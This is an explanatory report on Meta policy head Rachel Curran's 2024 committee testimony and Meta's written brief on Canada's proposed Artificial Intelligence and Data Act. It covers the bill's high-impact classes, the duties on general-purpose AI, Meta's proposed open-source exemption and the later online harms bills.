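# Rachel Curran and Meta's position on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

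## Rachel Curran and the bill she testified on

Rachel Curran is a Canadian lawyer and former political adviser who heads public policy in Canada for Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. On 7 February 2024 she told a committee of the House of Commons what Meta wanted changed in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed federal law on commercial AI systems that Parliament never passed. The company also filed a written brief that month, Meta's *Canada Bill C-27 (AIDA)* (2024). Its case is easier to check than most lobbying because the brief includes the disputed text and Meta's proposed replacement for each objection.

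Curran worked in government before joining the company. According to a biography from the Canada Strong and Free Network, a conservative organisation, she was chief of staff and adviser to two senior provincial ministers, on files ranging from law enforcement to liquor licensing, and spent four years as director of policy to Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister. She oversaw all the government's major initiatives in that job, including the annual budget of $280 billion, according to Policy Options' *Rachel Curran*, a contributor's note in a public policy magazine, though such notes tend to flatter. In October 2024 she confirmed to members of Parliament that she had been Harper's director of policy "for a number of years" (openparliament.ca, 2024). Afterwards she was a senior associate at Harper & Associates, the former prime minister's consulting firm, and taught political management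 at Carleton University, where she was practitioner-in-residence, according to the Global Leadership Summit's *Rachel Curran*, a speaker's page. She was also a regular panellist on the CBC's *Power & Politics* before she joined the public policy team at Facebook Canada.

Curran became Meta's head of public policy for Canada between April 2022 and May 2023. Kevin Chan, whom The Logic profiled in *Think Facebook's bad news?*, held the post when Facebook renamed itself Meta in autumn 2021. Curran's title was still Public Policy Manager when she testified on 26 April 2022 (openparliament.ca, 2022), but it was Head of Public Policy, Canada, by 8 May 2023 (openparliament.ca, 2023). According to the House of Commons transcript of that May meeting, she appeared with Chan, by then a global policy director, before a committee studying how tech giants evade regulation. She still holds the post. Shankar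 (2026), in *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada*, calls her Meta Canada's head of public policy on 5 November 2026. A newsletter passage quoted by Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, uses "director of public policy", apparently a loose version of the same title.

### Two versions of one bill

AIDA was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which the government tabled in June 2022. The other two parts proposed a new privacy law for the private sector and a tribunal to go with it. AIDA's main duties fell on the companies behind "high-impact" AI systems. The bill left the definition of that term to regulations, the detailed rules a government makes under a statute after Parliament passes it.

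Members of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which studied the bill, found this hard to work with. At the February 2024 hearing, recorded in the committee's official transcript, *Evidence* (2024), the Conservative member Rick Perkins complained that the drafters had left everything to regulation except the penalties. His colleague Brad Vis read out a provision for fines of up to 5% of a company's gross global revenue.

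François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, responded with amendments. He outlined them to the committee on 3 October 2023 and sent the full text on 28 November, some seventeen months after tabling the bill. The most consistent request from companies and parliamentarians alike, he wrote in the covering letter published by his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), was for more clarity. Under the amended definition a system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded" to fall within a class listed in a schedule to the act. There were seven classes:

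1. Employment: decisions on recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion, training, transfer or dismissal.
2. Services: decisions on whether to serve a person, with what type of service, at what cost and in what order of priority.
3. Biometric information: identifying people, except to authenticate them with their consent, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind.
4. Online content: moderating what appears on a platform such as a search engine or social media service, or deciding the order in which people see it.
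5. Health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which Health Canada already regulates.
6. Courts and administrative bodies: making a determination about a party to a case.
7. Policing: assisting peace officers in their law enforcement work.

Class 4 covers much of what Facebook and Instagram do, and it is the only class Meta asked the committee to delete.

The federal cabinet could add, change or remove classes on the list by regulation, after considering how severe and widespread the possible harm was, who would suffer it, and whether another law already dealt with it adequately. According to the department's guide to the amendments, the duties for systems within a class would increase with the risk, so a low-risk use would need only minimal safeguards.

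Still, it was unclear how far the classes reached. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, who testified alongside Curran, asked whether AI for police would still be high-impact if it amounted to autocorrect on a traffic ticket. Under the amended definition, the answer seems to depend on the software's intended use. A ticketing app sold to police forces, including its autocorrect, is plainly intended for policing, while an ordinary phone keyboard is not. The app's maker would then have to rely on the department's assurance that the maker's duties would be light.

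In its amendments, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also proposed separate obligations for whoever develops a model, whoever puts a finished system on the market and whoever runs it. The 2022 text had put the duties on a single category of "persons responsible", and AI developers had objected that they might be held responsible for what happened after a system left their control.

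A tool that ranks job applicants, for example, belongs in Class 1. The company supplying the underlying machine learning model (the part that has learned patterns from data) would have had to follow rules on the data used to develop it, take measures against biased output, and provide a model card, an information sheet about the model. The company selling the finished tool would have had more to do. Before launch, it would have had to assess the harm that the intended use or any other foreseeable use could cause, put safeguards in place and test them, check that the tool worked reliably even in unusual conditions, build in features for human oversight, and write an operating manual.

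The operator, meaning whoever ran the tool day to day, had to keep people overseeing it, give users a way to comment on its performance, and publish a plain-language description of how it was being used. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm had to investigate. If the suspicion proved right, the operator had to switch the tool off until better safeguards were in place and report the incident to a new official, the AI and Data Commissioner. An operator with reason to think the seller had skipped a step also had to make sure someone completed it.

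These duties would have begun only when a company put a model or system on the market or into use, so a laboratory would not have had to show compliance during research and development. Even this longer version left much to later regulations, including what a model card had to contain and how long existing systems would have to comply.

Two other changes mattered to Meta. First, the government added rules for general-purpose systems, meaning AI built for use in many fields, including uses its makers had not foreseen. A system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. Second, the government strengthened the commissioner, who would sit inside the industry department but take over the investigating powers that the 2022 text had given to the minister. The commissioner could also audit a company, through remote access to its systems if necessary. The minister would keep the power to order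 a company to fix problems.

### The hearing of 7 February 2024

The committee had not yet voted on any of this when Curran appeared, so its members had both the bill as tabled and the version the minister now wanted in front of them. She testified at meeting 109 of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Curran was Meta's only witness. Foster spoke for Amazon Web Services, Google sent three people and Microsoft sent two. Each company had five minutes for an opening statement before the members' questions.

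Perkins began by asking whether the government had consulted any of the four companies before it tabled the bill. All four said no, though Google's witness added "to my knowledge". The companies had since been in contact with the department. Curran said Meta had already raised its concerns about content moderation, remote access and general-purpose systems with officials there. These were the three subjects of her opening statement.

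Curran stated her overall position most clearly in an exchange with Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party. Masse recalled that she had worked for Harper, and that the US Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for deceiving users about their privacy. He said the committee could either trust a somewhat vague bill that regulations would fill in, or trust the industry and perhaps wait another five years for a law. Curran replied that Meta was not arguing against having a legal framework. She said the bill in its original form, without some of the minister's amendments, was "actually quite good and quite workable". Near the end of the session she called it "a pretty good bill".

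Perkins had complained that the bill was badly drafted because it fixed penalties for something it had not defined. Curran told the committee that this gap was useful, since Canada could have settled the details by regulation while other countries were still working out theirs. She said the amendments took a position on all of those open issues and would "box Canada into a regulatory framework" that might not match what emerged elsewhere.

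Meta was slightly less favourable to the 2022 text in its written brief than Curran was. It welcomed the added legal certainty about which uses count as high-impact and agreed that the act should contain an exhaustive list of them, which the original bill lacked. Curran's praise for the original is therefore best read as a preference for its light framework over most of what the minister had added, not as a request to pass the 2022 text unchanged.

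She also set Meta slightly apart from the other companies. Foster thought writing one law for every use of AI was "a bit of a fool's errand" and wanted regulators in fields such as health and finance to take the lead. Curran said Meta had also argued for a sector-by-sector approach in the past, but she was now prepared to work with a general statute. When Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked her whether the public could rely on the industry to regulate itself, she said no and described herself, after many years in government, as "a fan of smart regulation".

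Curran supported quick action more clearly than some other witnesses. The Liberal member Ryan Turnbull cited Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who had urged the committee earlier that week to hurry, and asked each witness whether Parliament needed to act with speed. Foster would not give a plain yes, but Curran did, saying that a law would help maintain public confidence in AI and in Meta's own products. She added, "Passing something is a good idea." Her support was conditional, however. When another Liberal, Viviane Lapointe, asked whether AIDA would help define what was expected of the companies, Curran answered "maybe". She said that if the amendments that worried Meta went through, the company would have to think about how to respond.

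Those conditions are in the brief, as five requests. Meta marked the first three as priorities, and they match the concerns in Curran's opening statement. The other two, which she had not raised there, it called "overarching":

1. Delete Class 4, so that content moderation and ranking would not count as high-impact.
2. Redefine general-purpose AI, and leave most of the specific duties to later regulations.
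3. Remove the commissioner's audit and remote search powers.
4. Narrow the definition of an AI system, which Meta thought could capture any software.
5. Exempt systems and models that are solely for scientific research, or that their makers release under an open-source or similarly permissive licence.

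## Whether content moderation and ranking should count as high-impact

Class 4, which Meta wanted deleted, covered any use of AI "in matters relating to" moderating content on an "online communications platform" or ranking it ("prioritization" in the amendments). Moderation means deciding which posts to remove, restrict or leave up.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote in its guide to the amendments that it had listed these systems because they have a large influence on what people encounter online and can be biased. It said that AI that processes language may misjudge minorities who speak or write in a distinctive way, and that AI that misses context may treat people who describe violence they have suffered the same as people who promote violence. The department also worried that ranking algorithms that learn from users' reactions can fall into feedback loops that harm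 vulnerable people, especially children.

Both examples of bias involve platforms wrongly suppressing speech. The department's written reasons for Class 4 were at least as much about platforms removing too much content as about removing too little, though critics mostly read it as a plan to have more removed.

### What a feed would have had to do

If AIDA had come into force and Meta had wanted to launch a new ranking system for Facebook's feed, it would have had the duties of both a supplier and an operator, because it builds and runs the feed.

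Before the launch, section 10(1) would have required Meta to assess the harm the system could foreseeably cause. For example, the system might show a teenager who watches one dieting video a stream of more extreme ones. Meta would have had to take measures against such harm, test whether they worked, and build in any human oversight features the regulations required. Section 10(2) would have required it to keep records of all this, and of the data and processes behind the system.

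Once the feed was running, section 11(1) would have required Meta to keep looking for risks and testing its safeguards, to have people oversee the system, and to give users a way to send feedback. Meta would also have had to publish a plain-language description of how it used the system and what it did to reduce the risks. Section 12 would have required a written accountability framework setting out who was responsible for what and how staff should report serious harm.

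Facebook's existing feed would have come under the same rules by a date set in regulations. Section 10.2 might have been more of a burden, because a changed system would have counted as a new one if the change could create different risks or weaken the safeguards. A company that often adjusts its ranking might therefore have had to repeat the section 10 work many times. Meta did not mention this in its brief.

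The harshest rule was the duty in section 11(1)(g) to switch off a system that had led, "directly or indirectly", to serious harm. The guide gives death and bodily harm as examples, and the duty also covered near misses. On a literal reading, one confirmed case of self-harm linked to recommendations could have required Meta to switch off Facebook's ranking across Canada.

Meta could presumably have shown posts in date order in the meantime. Stopping a moderation system is riskier, since a faulty filter may still catch many harmful posts. Meta warned in its brief that Class 4 would lead to "less effective content moderation". It did not explain how, but having to stop a faulty filter is one way this could have happened.

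None of these duties specified which posts a platform should remove or promote. However, sections 10 and 11 also required companies to take "all measures prescribed by regulation", and nobody yet knew what those would be.

### How risky ranking is

Meta argued that all uses on the high-impact list should be about equally risky, and it proposed as a benchmark those that might have "legal or similarly significant effects". It wrote that AI in hiring, health care or policing can have such effects, but content ranking does not. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had made much the same objection in October 2023. He told IT World Canada that he was surprised to see the government equate AI search with bias in hiring or uses by law enforcement.

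The department partly agreed. It wrote in the guide that bias in these systems did not necessarily have "immediate impacts on an individual's health, well-being, or livelihood", but could affect fairness and autonomy across society. The real disagreement was therefore over whether many small effects can add up to a high impact. Meta's brief does not address that question, or the possible harm to children. Its comparison with hiring and health care also leaves out moderation, which can have a large effect on one person. Curran told the committee how much small businesses gain from Meta's platforms, and a business could lose income if an automated system wrongly removed its page.

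The other classes do not meet a standard of uniform risk either. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services noted that a video call for a job interview may use AI to blur the background. That is arguably a use "in matters relating to" recruitment, yet Meta did not ask for the employment class to be removed. The department's assurance that low-risk uses would need only minimal safeguards would have helped here, but it was in the guide, and the amendments themselves only allowed regulations to treat categories of system differently (section 37.1).

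One of Curran's examples of overreach was a Canadian company using an automated system to rank camping gear. This probably would not have fallen under Class 4. That class's ranking provision covers only "such content", meaning content on an "online communications platform", a term the amendments do not define. Their two examples of such platforms are search engines and social media services, and a shop listing its own tents does not resemble either. Class 2 covers prioritizing services to individuals, but camping gear is not a service. A marketplace where strangers post listings and message each other would be a harder case. The amendments clearly covered Curran's other examples, a social media feed and YouTube recommendations.

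### A threshold for material harm

Curran wanted to replace Class 4 with a threshold of "material harm", so that a use would count as high-impact only if it could cause serious enough harm. Parliament could then name specific uses of concern, and she suggested employment, accommodation, credit, health care and election disinformation.

She was right that the bill had no such threshold for deciding which systems it covered. "Serious harm" mattered only later, as the trigger for the duty to stop a system and report. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, had complained in 2023 that "any scintilla of potential harm" could in theory bring a system under the act. He noted that Canada's consumer product safety law is limited to "unreasonable" hazards. European legislators were then considering a definition of significant risk based on how severe, intense, probable and lasting the effects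 would be. Google's Jeanette Patell proposed similar factors at the hearing, including the scale of use.

Curran raised the idea of a threshold several times, but Meta's brief contains no wording for one. The idea is also hard to reconcile with the brief's request for an exhaustive list, which Meta wanted for the sake of legal certainty. When the Liberal member Ryan Turnbull doubted that legislators could predict every use, Curran replied that the threshold could apply to "an infinite range" of uses, alongside a list that kept growing. A company can check an exhaustive list to see whether the law applies to it, but under a general threshold it has to judge the harm for itself, and the regulator may disagree. The two requests would be compatible if the threshold only narrowed the listed classes, but that is not what Curran described to Turnbull.

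A threshold might not have kept Meta's feed out of the act either. Simon Kennedy, the industry department's deputy minister, later gave the example of a system that keeps showing young people content about how to harm themselves, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #123 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The harm from such a system would surely count as material. Election disinformation, which Curran was willing to name in the bill, spreads largely through the kind of systems that Class 4 covered. Depending on the wording, her alternative could have brought back much of what Meta wanted to delete.

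A threshold would have worked less well for harm to society as a whole, because the bill defined harm as harm to an individual, such as physical or psychological injury or damage to property. A witness quoted in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) transcript for 5 December called this "so specific, siloed and individualized" that it made the law toothless. In the committee's *Evidence, Number 107* (2024), Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, asked members to add collective and systemic harms. Without that change, a threshold would have excluded the cumulative effects that were the department's main reason for Class 4.

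### Whether Class 4 made Canada an outlier

Meta called Class 4 "an outlier in the field of both AI and content regulation" and said it would separate Canada from the United States and the European Union. Geist had also thought Canada would be an outlier.

They were right as far as AI law goes. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list in the EU's AI Act. The final act, adopted in 2024, leaves them off that list. Class 4 was therefore close to a proposal that European legislators had seriously considered and then dropped. The United States had no federal AI law with a comparable list.

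Meta's claim about content regulation is much weaker, because the EU already had the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. As Sookman described it, the largest platforms must assess and mitigate risks such as the spread of disinformation and illegal content, threats to free expression, and harm to children's mental health. Independent auditors check this work, and the European Commission supervises the platforms. The act also requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram are among the largest platforms, so in Europe Meta already had to do much of what Class 4 would have required in Canada.

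Meta could have made more of the fact that Class 4 had no minimum size, whereas the strictest European duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The department's guide also referred to "large" platforms, but Class 4 as written could have covered a small discussion forum with an AI spam filter. The commissioner would have had to consider a company's size when enforcing the act, but a size limit in the schedule would have been clearer and would have brought Class 4 closer to the European approach without removing the class.

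### Regulating speech through the back door

The Conservative member Rick Perkins first used the phrase "back door" when he asked Curran whether Class 4 was a backdoor way to do Bill C-11, the 2023 law that extended Canada's broadcasting rules to streaming services. She said yes, though she was not sure it was deliberate. She told the committee that if ranking came under an onerous regulatory system, government regulators would ultimately decide what Meta should show Canadians.

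Perkins later made a stronger claim, telling the committee that the schedule "allows the government to moderate content Canadians can see online", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. That overstates the schedule's effect. The duties concerned harm and "biased output", a term that the department linked to the Canadian Human Rights Act's protections against discrimination, and no section expressly gave officials control over individual posts. Still, the government could have prescribed further measures, and the minister could have ordered a company to take specific steps to comply. For instance, a regulation that made platforms demote false health claims might have qualified as a measure against harm. The concern was reasonable, but it depended on regulations that did not exist yet.

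Officials did little to settle the question. The department's written reasons for Class 4 do not mention misinformation, but Perkins said that Kennedy had told a business breakfast in November 2023 that the provision was meant to tackle it. In April 2024 members ordered the department to hand over Kennedy's speaking notes, as openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #118 for Industry, Science and Technology* shows. Kennedy later told them that his department had prepared a text but he had spoken off the cuff. His colleague Mark Schaan said the reference was to AI systems that might "highlight biased information to Canadians". Perkins then asked which biases the government meant, and Kennedy answered with his example about self-harm. Neither official mentioned the link with discrimination law, which would have been a narrower and more reassuring answer.

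At the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois said the content on Meta's platforms was not random and asked Curran for a clear answer on whether the company chooses what people see. "Yes, it does," Curran replied. She explained that Meta's systems largely follow signals of what users are interested in, and that users can click on "Why am I seeing this?" to find out more. Her answer made it difficult to present Class 4 as interference with a neutral feed.

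Curran added that Meta would be happy for governments to define misinformation, because enforcing their rules would be easier than arguing daily about where to draw the line. Garon thought this contradictory and asked why she objected to Class 4 if she accepted an online hate law that led to the same outcome. Curran answered that rules on speech are constitutionally sensitive, with federal and provincial aspects, and deserve their own open debate.

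This seems a fair reply. A company can, without contradiction, accept limits that Parliament has debated and object to limits that a department writes afterwards. Sookman, who supports action against online harms, also thought it "singularly inappropriate" to leave decisions on moderation to a minister without a full public debate. Curran's other reason was less convincing. She said that under an AI bill Meta would be unable to explain to users why it showed or restricted something. Nothing in the amendments would have prevented Meta from explaining its decisions, and section 11(1)(f) would have required it to publish an explanation of the system.

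### The online harms bills

On 26 February 2024, less than three weeks after Curran testified, the government tabled the bill she had been waiting for. Bill C-63 contained an Online Harms Act with penalties of up to 6% of a company's global revenue or $10 million, whichever was greater. Curran gave a friendly but noncommittal response, saying that Meta looked forward to "collaborating with lawmakers and industry peers", in a statement quoted in The Logic's *Meta, child-safety advocates cautiously welcome Online Harms Act*. The bill got no further than second reading, when members debate a bill in principle, and died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to openparliament.ca's *Bill C-63*.

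Sam Andrey, a technology policy researcher at Toronto Metropolitan University, wanted online safety legislation to go ahead. But in committee testimony published by openparliament.ca, he said he was "pleasantly surprised" that AIDA might cover recommendation systems. He thought this could be useful if the online safety bill stalled or dealt mainly with material such as child sexual exploitation and terrorism. Cabinet could have made Class 4 temporary by removing it from the list once an online harms act was in force.

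The government tried again on 10 June 2026 with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill covers the same seven categories of harmful content as C-63, according to Blakes' *Canada’s Digital Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. Misinformation is not one of the categories, which include child sexual victimisation, content that induces a child to self-harm, cyberbullying, hatred, terrorism and intimate images shared without consent, as listed in Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

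Under Bill C-34, social media services would have to reduce the risk that users encounter harmful content and submit a safety plan to a new Digital Safety Commission. Some would also have to keep children under 16 from having accounts unless they could show that their service was safe for them. In its case for the bill, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the Government of Canada blames recommendation systems and engagement-based feeds, among other features, for amplifying harmful content. The bill's summary, in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), does not mention ranking by name, but feeds would come under the general duty to limit exposure to harmful content and under rules on design features to protect children, which the government would set by regulation.

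This is largely what Curran had asked for, since Parliament can debate the categories of content openly. But Meta would still have to decide what counts as misinformation, which she had said the company wanted governments to define. The bill's summary also includes nothing like the checks for bias against minority speakers that Class 4 would have required.

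## Generative AI: duties on model makers, labels and elections

Curran's second objection in February 2024 was to the minister's rules for general-purpose systems, which include the large language models behind chatbots. She told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the rules were "not appropriately tailored to risk" and looked more like the requirements for truly high-impact systems.

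The resemblance is real. Under section 7 of the amended bill, whoever first put a general-purpose system on the market would have had to do the following beforehand:

1. Follow rules, to be set by regulation, on the data used to develop it.
2. Assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause.
3. Put safeguards in place against harm and biased output, and test them.
4. Build in features that let people oversee the system.
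5. Write a plain-language description of what it could and could not do, and of its risks.
6. Make "best efforts" to ensure that the public could recognise its text, images, audio or video as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software.
7. Have a qualified third party assess whether it had done all this.

Most of these duties also applied to high-impact systems, but the outside assessment did not. A company selling software to screen job applicants could have checked its own compliance, while the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would have needed an outside assessor. In its guide to the amendments, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada justified special rules for general-purpose systems by their scale and the unpredictable ways people use them, but it gave no reason for the outside assessment.

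That assessment could also have been required often, because some changes made a system count as new, as with high-impact systems. Under section 8.1, these included any change that made the plain-language description inaccurate. Adding image generation to a text chatbot would probably have made it count as new. Foster, the Amazon Web Services witness, told the committee that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars even before an audit.

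Other worries about the rules were exaggerated. The definition of general-purpose systems covered those designed for many fields and purposes. Perkins thought it would also cover software that a seafood company in his riding used to tell surf clams from scallops if other companies bought it, but the software would still have had only one purpose.

### Meta's replacement for section 7

Meta asked the committee to replace sections 7 to 8.2 with a single duty. Anyone who designed, developed or supplied a general-purpose model or system would have to give the businesses deploying it the technical documentation they needed, with the details set by regulation. Meta argued that experts were still working out the right technical requirements, and that regulations and codes of conduct written with industry would suit the technology better than duties fixed in the act.

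Meta also wanted the act to distinguish a model from a system. A model from Llama, Meta's family of language models, is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. It does nothing until someone builds software around it. Meta AI, the company's chatbot, is a system that combines a Llama model with an interface, instructions and filters. If another company downloads Llama and builds a health advice app, that company decides who uses the app and which safeguards it has, and Meta may not know the app exists.

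Meta was right that the amendments blurred this distinction. The government had written separate duties for models and systems in high-impact uses, but it put all general-purpose AI under the word "system". Still, section 8.2 already required whoever ran the AI to monitor it and switch it off after serious harm, so Meta would not have had to supervise the health app.

The model's maker is best placed to do most of what remained in section 7. Only the maker knows in detail what data went into the model, and it can test the model before anyone else has it. The distinction is therefore a good reason to divide the duties more carefully, but Meta's text removed nearly all of them, for both models and finished systems. Meta both makes and deploys Meta AI, so for that product it would have been both the provider and the recipient of the required documentation.

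Meta's proposal would have kept some protections. Meta did not ask to remove section 6, which would have required a chatbot to identify itself as AI if a person might mistake it for a human, and it proposed no changes to the accountability framework in section 12. A general-purpose system intended for a high-impact use such as hiring would still have had to meet the high-impact rules. But Meta's version of section 7 mentions only documentation, so it is unclear whether regulators could later have used it to require testing or watermarks.

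The brief is also inconsistent about the most powerful models. Meta praised European legislators for separating ordinary general-purpose models from those that carry "systemic risk", and called such distinctions critical to a risk-based approach, but its own draft has no stricter tier for the riskier models.

Meta's proposed definition of an AI system might have excluded even more. The government's definition covered any technological system that uses a model to make inferences and generate output. Meta's required a system to meet six conditions, the last of which was that it use its inputs or outputs to "iteratively improve" its performance. A chatbot can refer back to earlier messages, but its language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Read literally, Meta's definition could have left many chatbots outside the act, unless later retraining by the developer counted as improvement.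 Meta probably did not intend this, since its stated aim was to exclude ordinary software.

### The open-source exemption

Meta wrote an exemption for open-source AI into its proposed text in three places:

- The definition of a general-purpose model would leave out models released under "a free and open source license, or a similarly permissive license".
- Section 7(2) would free the makers of open models from obligations set by regulation, provided that they published the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.
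- Section 3(4) would exclude openly licensed systems and models, "including their output", from the whole act.

The third version makes the other two almost redundant. It also makes the publication conditions in section 7(2) pointless, because a model's licence alone would put it outside the act, whether or not it met them.

People disagreed about whether Llama had such a licence. When Meta filed its brief, the current version was Llama 2, which most businesses could use commercially for free. But companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 was released needed Meta's permission, and the licence prohibited using the model to improve a competing language model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, said the licence did not qualify.

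The words "similarly permissive" would probably have solved this problem for Meta. Its definition of a general-purpose model described such a licence as one that lets deployers "use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the software. The Llama 2 licence grants the same six permissions in the same order. The exemption fits Llama closely, though a regulator could have argued that the licence's ban on helping competitors was not very permissive.

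Meta defined a general-purpose system as one based on a general-purpose model, so if Llama did not count as a general-purpose model, a chatbot built on it might not count as a general-purpose system either. Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, could then have been exempt even from the documentation duty, although Meta does not release it as open source.

The reference to output in section 3(4) raises a similar problem, because a company using Llama to rank job applicants could have argued that the rankings were the output of an exempt model. A court might well have rejected this, since hiring was the first class on the high-impact list. In its written rationale, Meta argued only for exempting the providers of open models, so the drafting seems to go further than that argument.

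There is a good case for treating open models differently. Meta argued that they give researchers and businesses wide access to AI and that a broad community can test and improve them. Outsiders can also examine an open model in ways they can't examine one offered only as a chatbot. Compliance costs matter more for a small developer who gives a model away than for Meta, and an expensive outside assessment might stop that developer from releasing it.

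Kevin Chan, a public policy director at Meta, developed the case in October 2025, when he and Curran appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, which was studying AI and the creative industries. According to *Evidence of meeting #8 for Canadian Heritage*, he said that people had downloaded Llama more than a billion times and that organisations could run it on their own computers without sending data to Meta. For example, North Dakota's Legislative Council had piloted a Llama-based tool on local hardware to summarise more than 1,000 draft bills. He said Canadian federal departments were also using Llama, with government data staying inside the government.

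Those are real advantages, especially for organisations with sensitive data. They are a reason to let companies release open models, but they do not justify exempting the maker from every duty before release.

When the Conservative member Rachael Thomas asked how AI increases transparency, Chan said he meant open-source AI, since people can download a model, "poke and prod it" and see its weights. Writers and publishers at the same hearing wanted a different kind of transparency. Erin Finlay of Access Copyright, which licenses published works, asked that AI companies disclose the works they had used in training. Publishing a model's weights does not disclose those works, because the weights contain no readable list of them. Meta's exemption did not require publishing the training data either.

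The main argument against the exemption is that a company cannot recall released weights. If Meta discovered that a Llama model gave useful help with a cyberattack, it could publish a safer version, but anyone could keep the old one. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for one the company can later change or switch off. Meta's proposal would have removed the duty to test open models. Outside researchers might still have found problems, but they would have had no obligation to look, and could have done so only after the model was available to everyone.

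The European Union's AI Act also makes allowance for open source, as Meta noted, and the publication conditions in Meta's section 7(2) closely follow the European text. But the European exemption is much narrower than Meta's. Makers of open general-purpose models are excused from some documentation duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk, which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024, took nearly four times that many.

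A separate European exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk uses or the duty to mark AI-generated content. The European Commission also said in 2025 guidelines that a licence with restrictions based on the number of users is not free and open source. Llama would thus have been completely exempt in Canada under Meta's wording, but would have had little or no exemption in Europe.

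An exemption that depends on the licence also lasts only as long as the company keeps releasing its models. Chan told the heritage committee that Meta's approach kept innovation from being "concentrated in the hands of a few". Less than three months earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

### Labels and the altered Biden video

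The provisions Meta wanted deleted included the duty to make AI output recognisable. Yet Curran told the industry committee that Meta would soon label AI-generated images on its platforms, and would label AI-generated video and audio when that became technically feasible. Meta already required advertisers to disclose AI-generated content in political and social issue ads.

These positions are compatible, since a company can do something voluntarily and oppose a law that requires it. But section 7 would have applied to the company whose AI made an image, while Meta's labels appeared on the platform where someone posted it. To label an image from another company's generator, Meta has to recognise it, most easily by finding a marker that the generator left. Section 7 would have pushed other companies to add the markers that Meta needed for its own labels.

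Meta had called several of the general-purpose duties infeasible, without singling this one out. The department wrote in its guide that it had chosen a "best efforts" standard because watermarking was still "a work in progress". However, the clause also required companies to take every measure that regulations might prescribe, with no such allowance. Open models would have been particularly difficult, because someone running a downloaded copy can often remove the step that adds a watermark. Meta could have asked for an allowance for open models and left the rest of the clause in place.

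Curran's account of Meta's existing rules was less reliable. The Liberal member Viviane Lapointe asked her about a manipulated video of Joe Biden, then the US president, that Meta had left on Facebook. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, had ruled on the case two days before the hearing. Curran said the board had found that Meta "made the wrong decision in this case".

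The Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision. According to the board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the seven-second clip repeated a moment from real footage so that Biden appeared to touch his adult granddaughter's chest inappropriately. Meta's manipulated media policy banned only videos made or altered with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. This clip used no AI and did not show Biden saying anything he had not said. The board also thought the repetition was obvious and so unlikely to mislead an average user.

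The board called the policy's rules "incoherent" and recommended extending them to audio, to actions as well as speech, and to every method of editing. It also wanted Meta to define the harms the policy was meant to prevent, such as interference with the right to vote. It recommended labelling posts that broke no other rule instead of removing them.

Curran's mistake about the ruling made Meta look worse than it had to, but her other statements made its policy look better than it was. She told Garon that Meta did not allow deepfake video or audio. Later she told Lapointe that Meta had clear policies against misleading manipulated media, "whether it's video or audio", and removed such content. But the manipulated media policy did not cover audio, and the board had just found the policy confusing. Fact-checkers could rate altered audio, and Meta could then label it and show it to fewer people,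 but Meta did not ban it.

Lapointe had also asked what Meta would do differently under AIDA, but Curran did not answer that part. Meta would probably do nothing differently with the Biden clip under section 7. *Altered Video of President Biden*, Meta's page on the case, notes that the video was not a deepfake, because nobody had used AI to make it. Neither a duty to make AI output detectable nor a label for AI-generated images would have affected it. The board's criticism of rules based on how someone made a video therefore also applies to this part of section 7.

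Meta accepted much of the board's advice in April 2024, saying it would label more AI-generated video, audio and images and, from July, stop removing manipulated videos that broke no other rule. The removal policy that Curran had described to Lapointe lasted only a few more months. Photographers complained that the new "Made with AI" label appeared on real photos after minor editing. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024, and in September it moved the label into a menu on content that AI had only edited.

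### Using existing laws for deepfakes and elections

Curran thought Parliament could deal with several of these harms faster by amending existing laws. Conservative MP Ryan Williams had raised sexual deepfakes, including those of Taylor Swift, and an AI imitation of Johnny Cash singing "Barbie Girl". Curran replied that Bill C-27 would not address deepfakes, "at least not anytime soon". She suggested amending the Criminal Code for deepfakes, the Canada Elections Act for election disinformation and the Copyright Act for the use of creators' work in developing AI.

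This proposal was sensible for people who misuse AI. A criminal law can define and punish spreading a sexual deepfake of a former partner, while AIDA mainly dealt with the precautions companies take. But Curran went too far in saying that the bill would not address deepfakes, since its duty to make AI output recognisable was aimed at synthetic media. A Criminal Code offence would not require the maker of an image generator to test it or add a watermark. The Copyright Act is also a poor fit for the Johnny Cash example, because it protects songs and recordings but generally not the sound of a person's voice.

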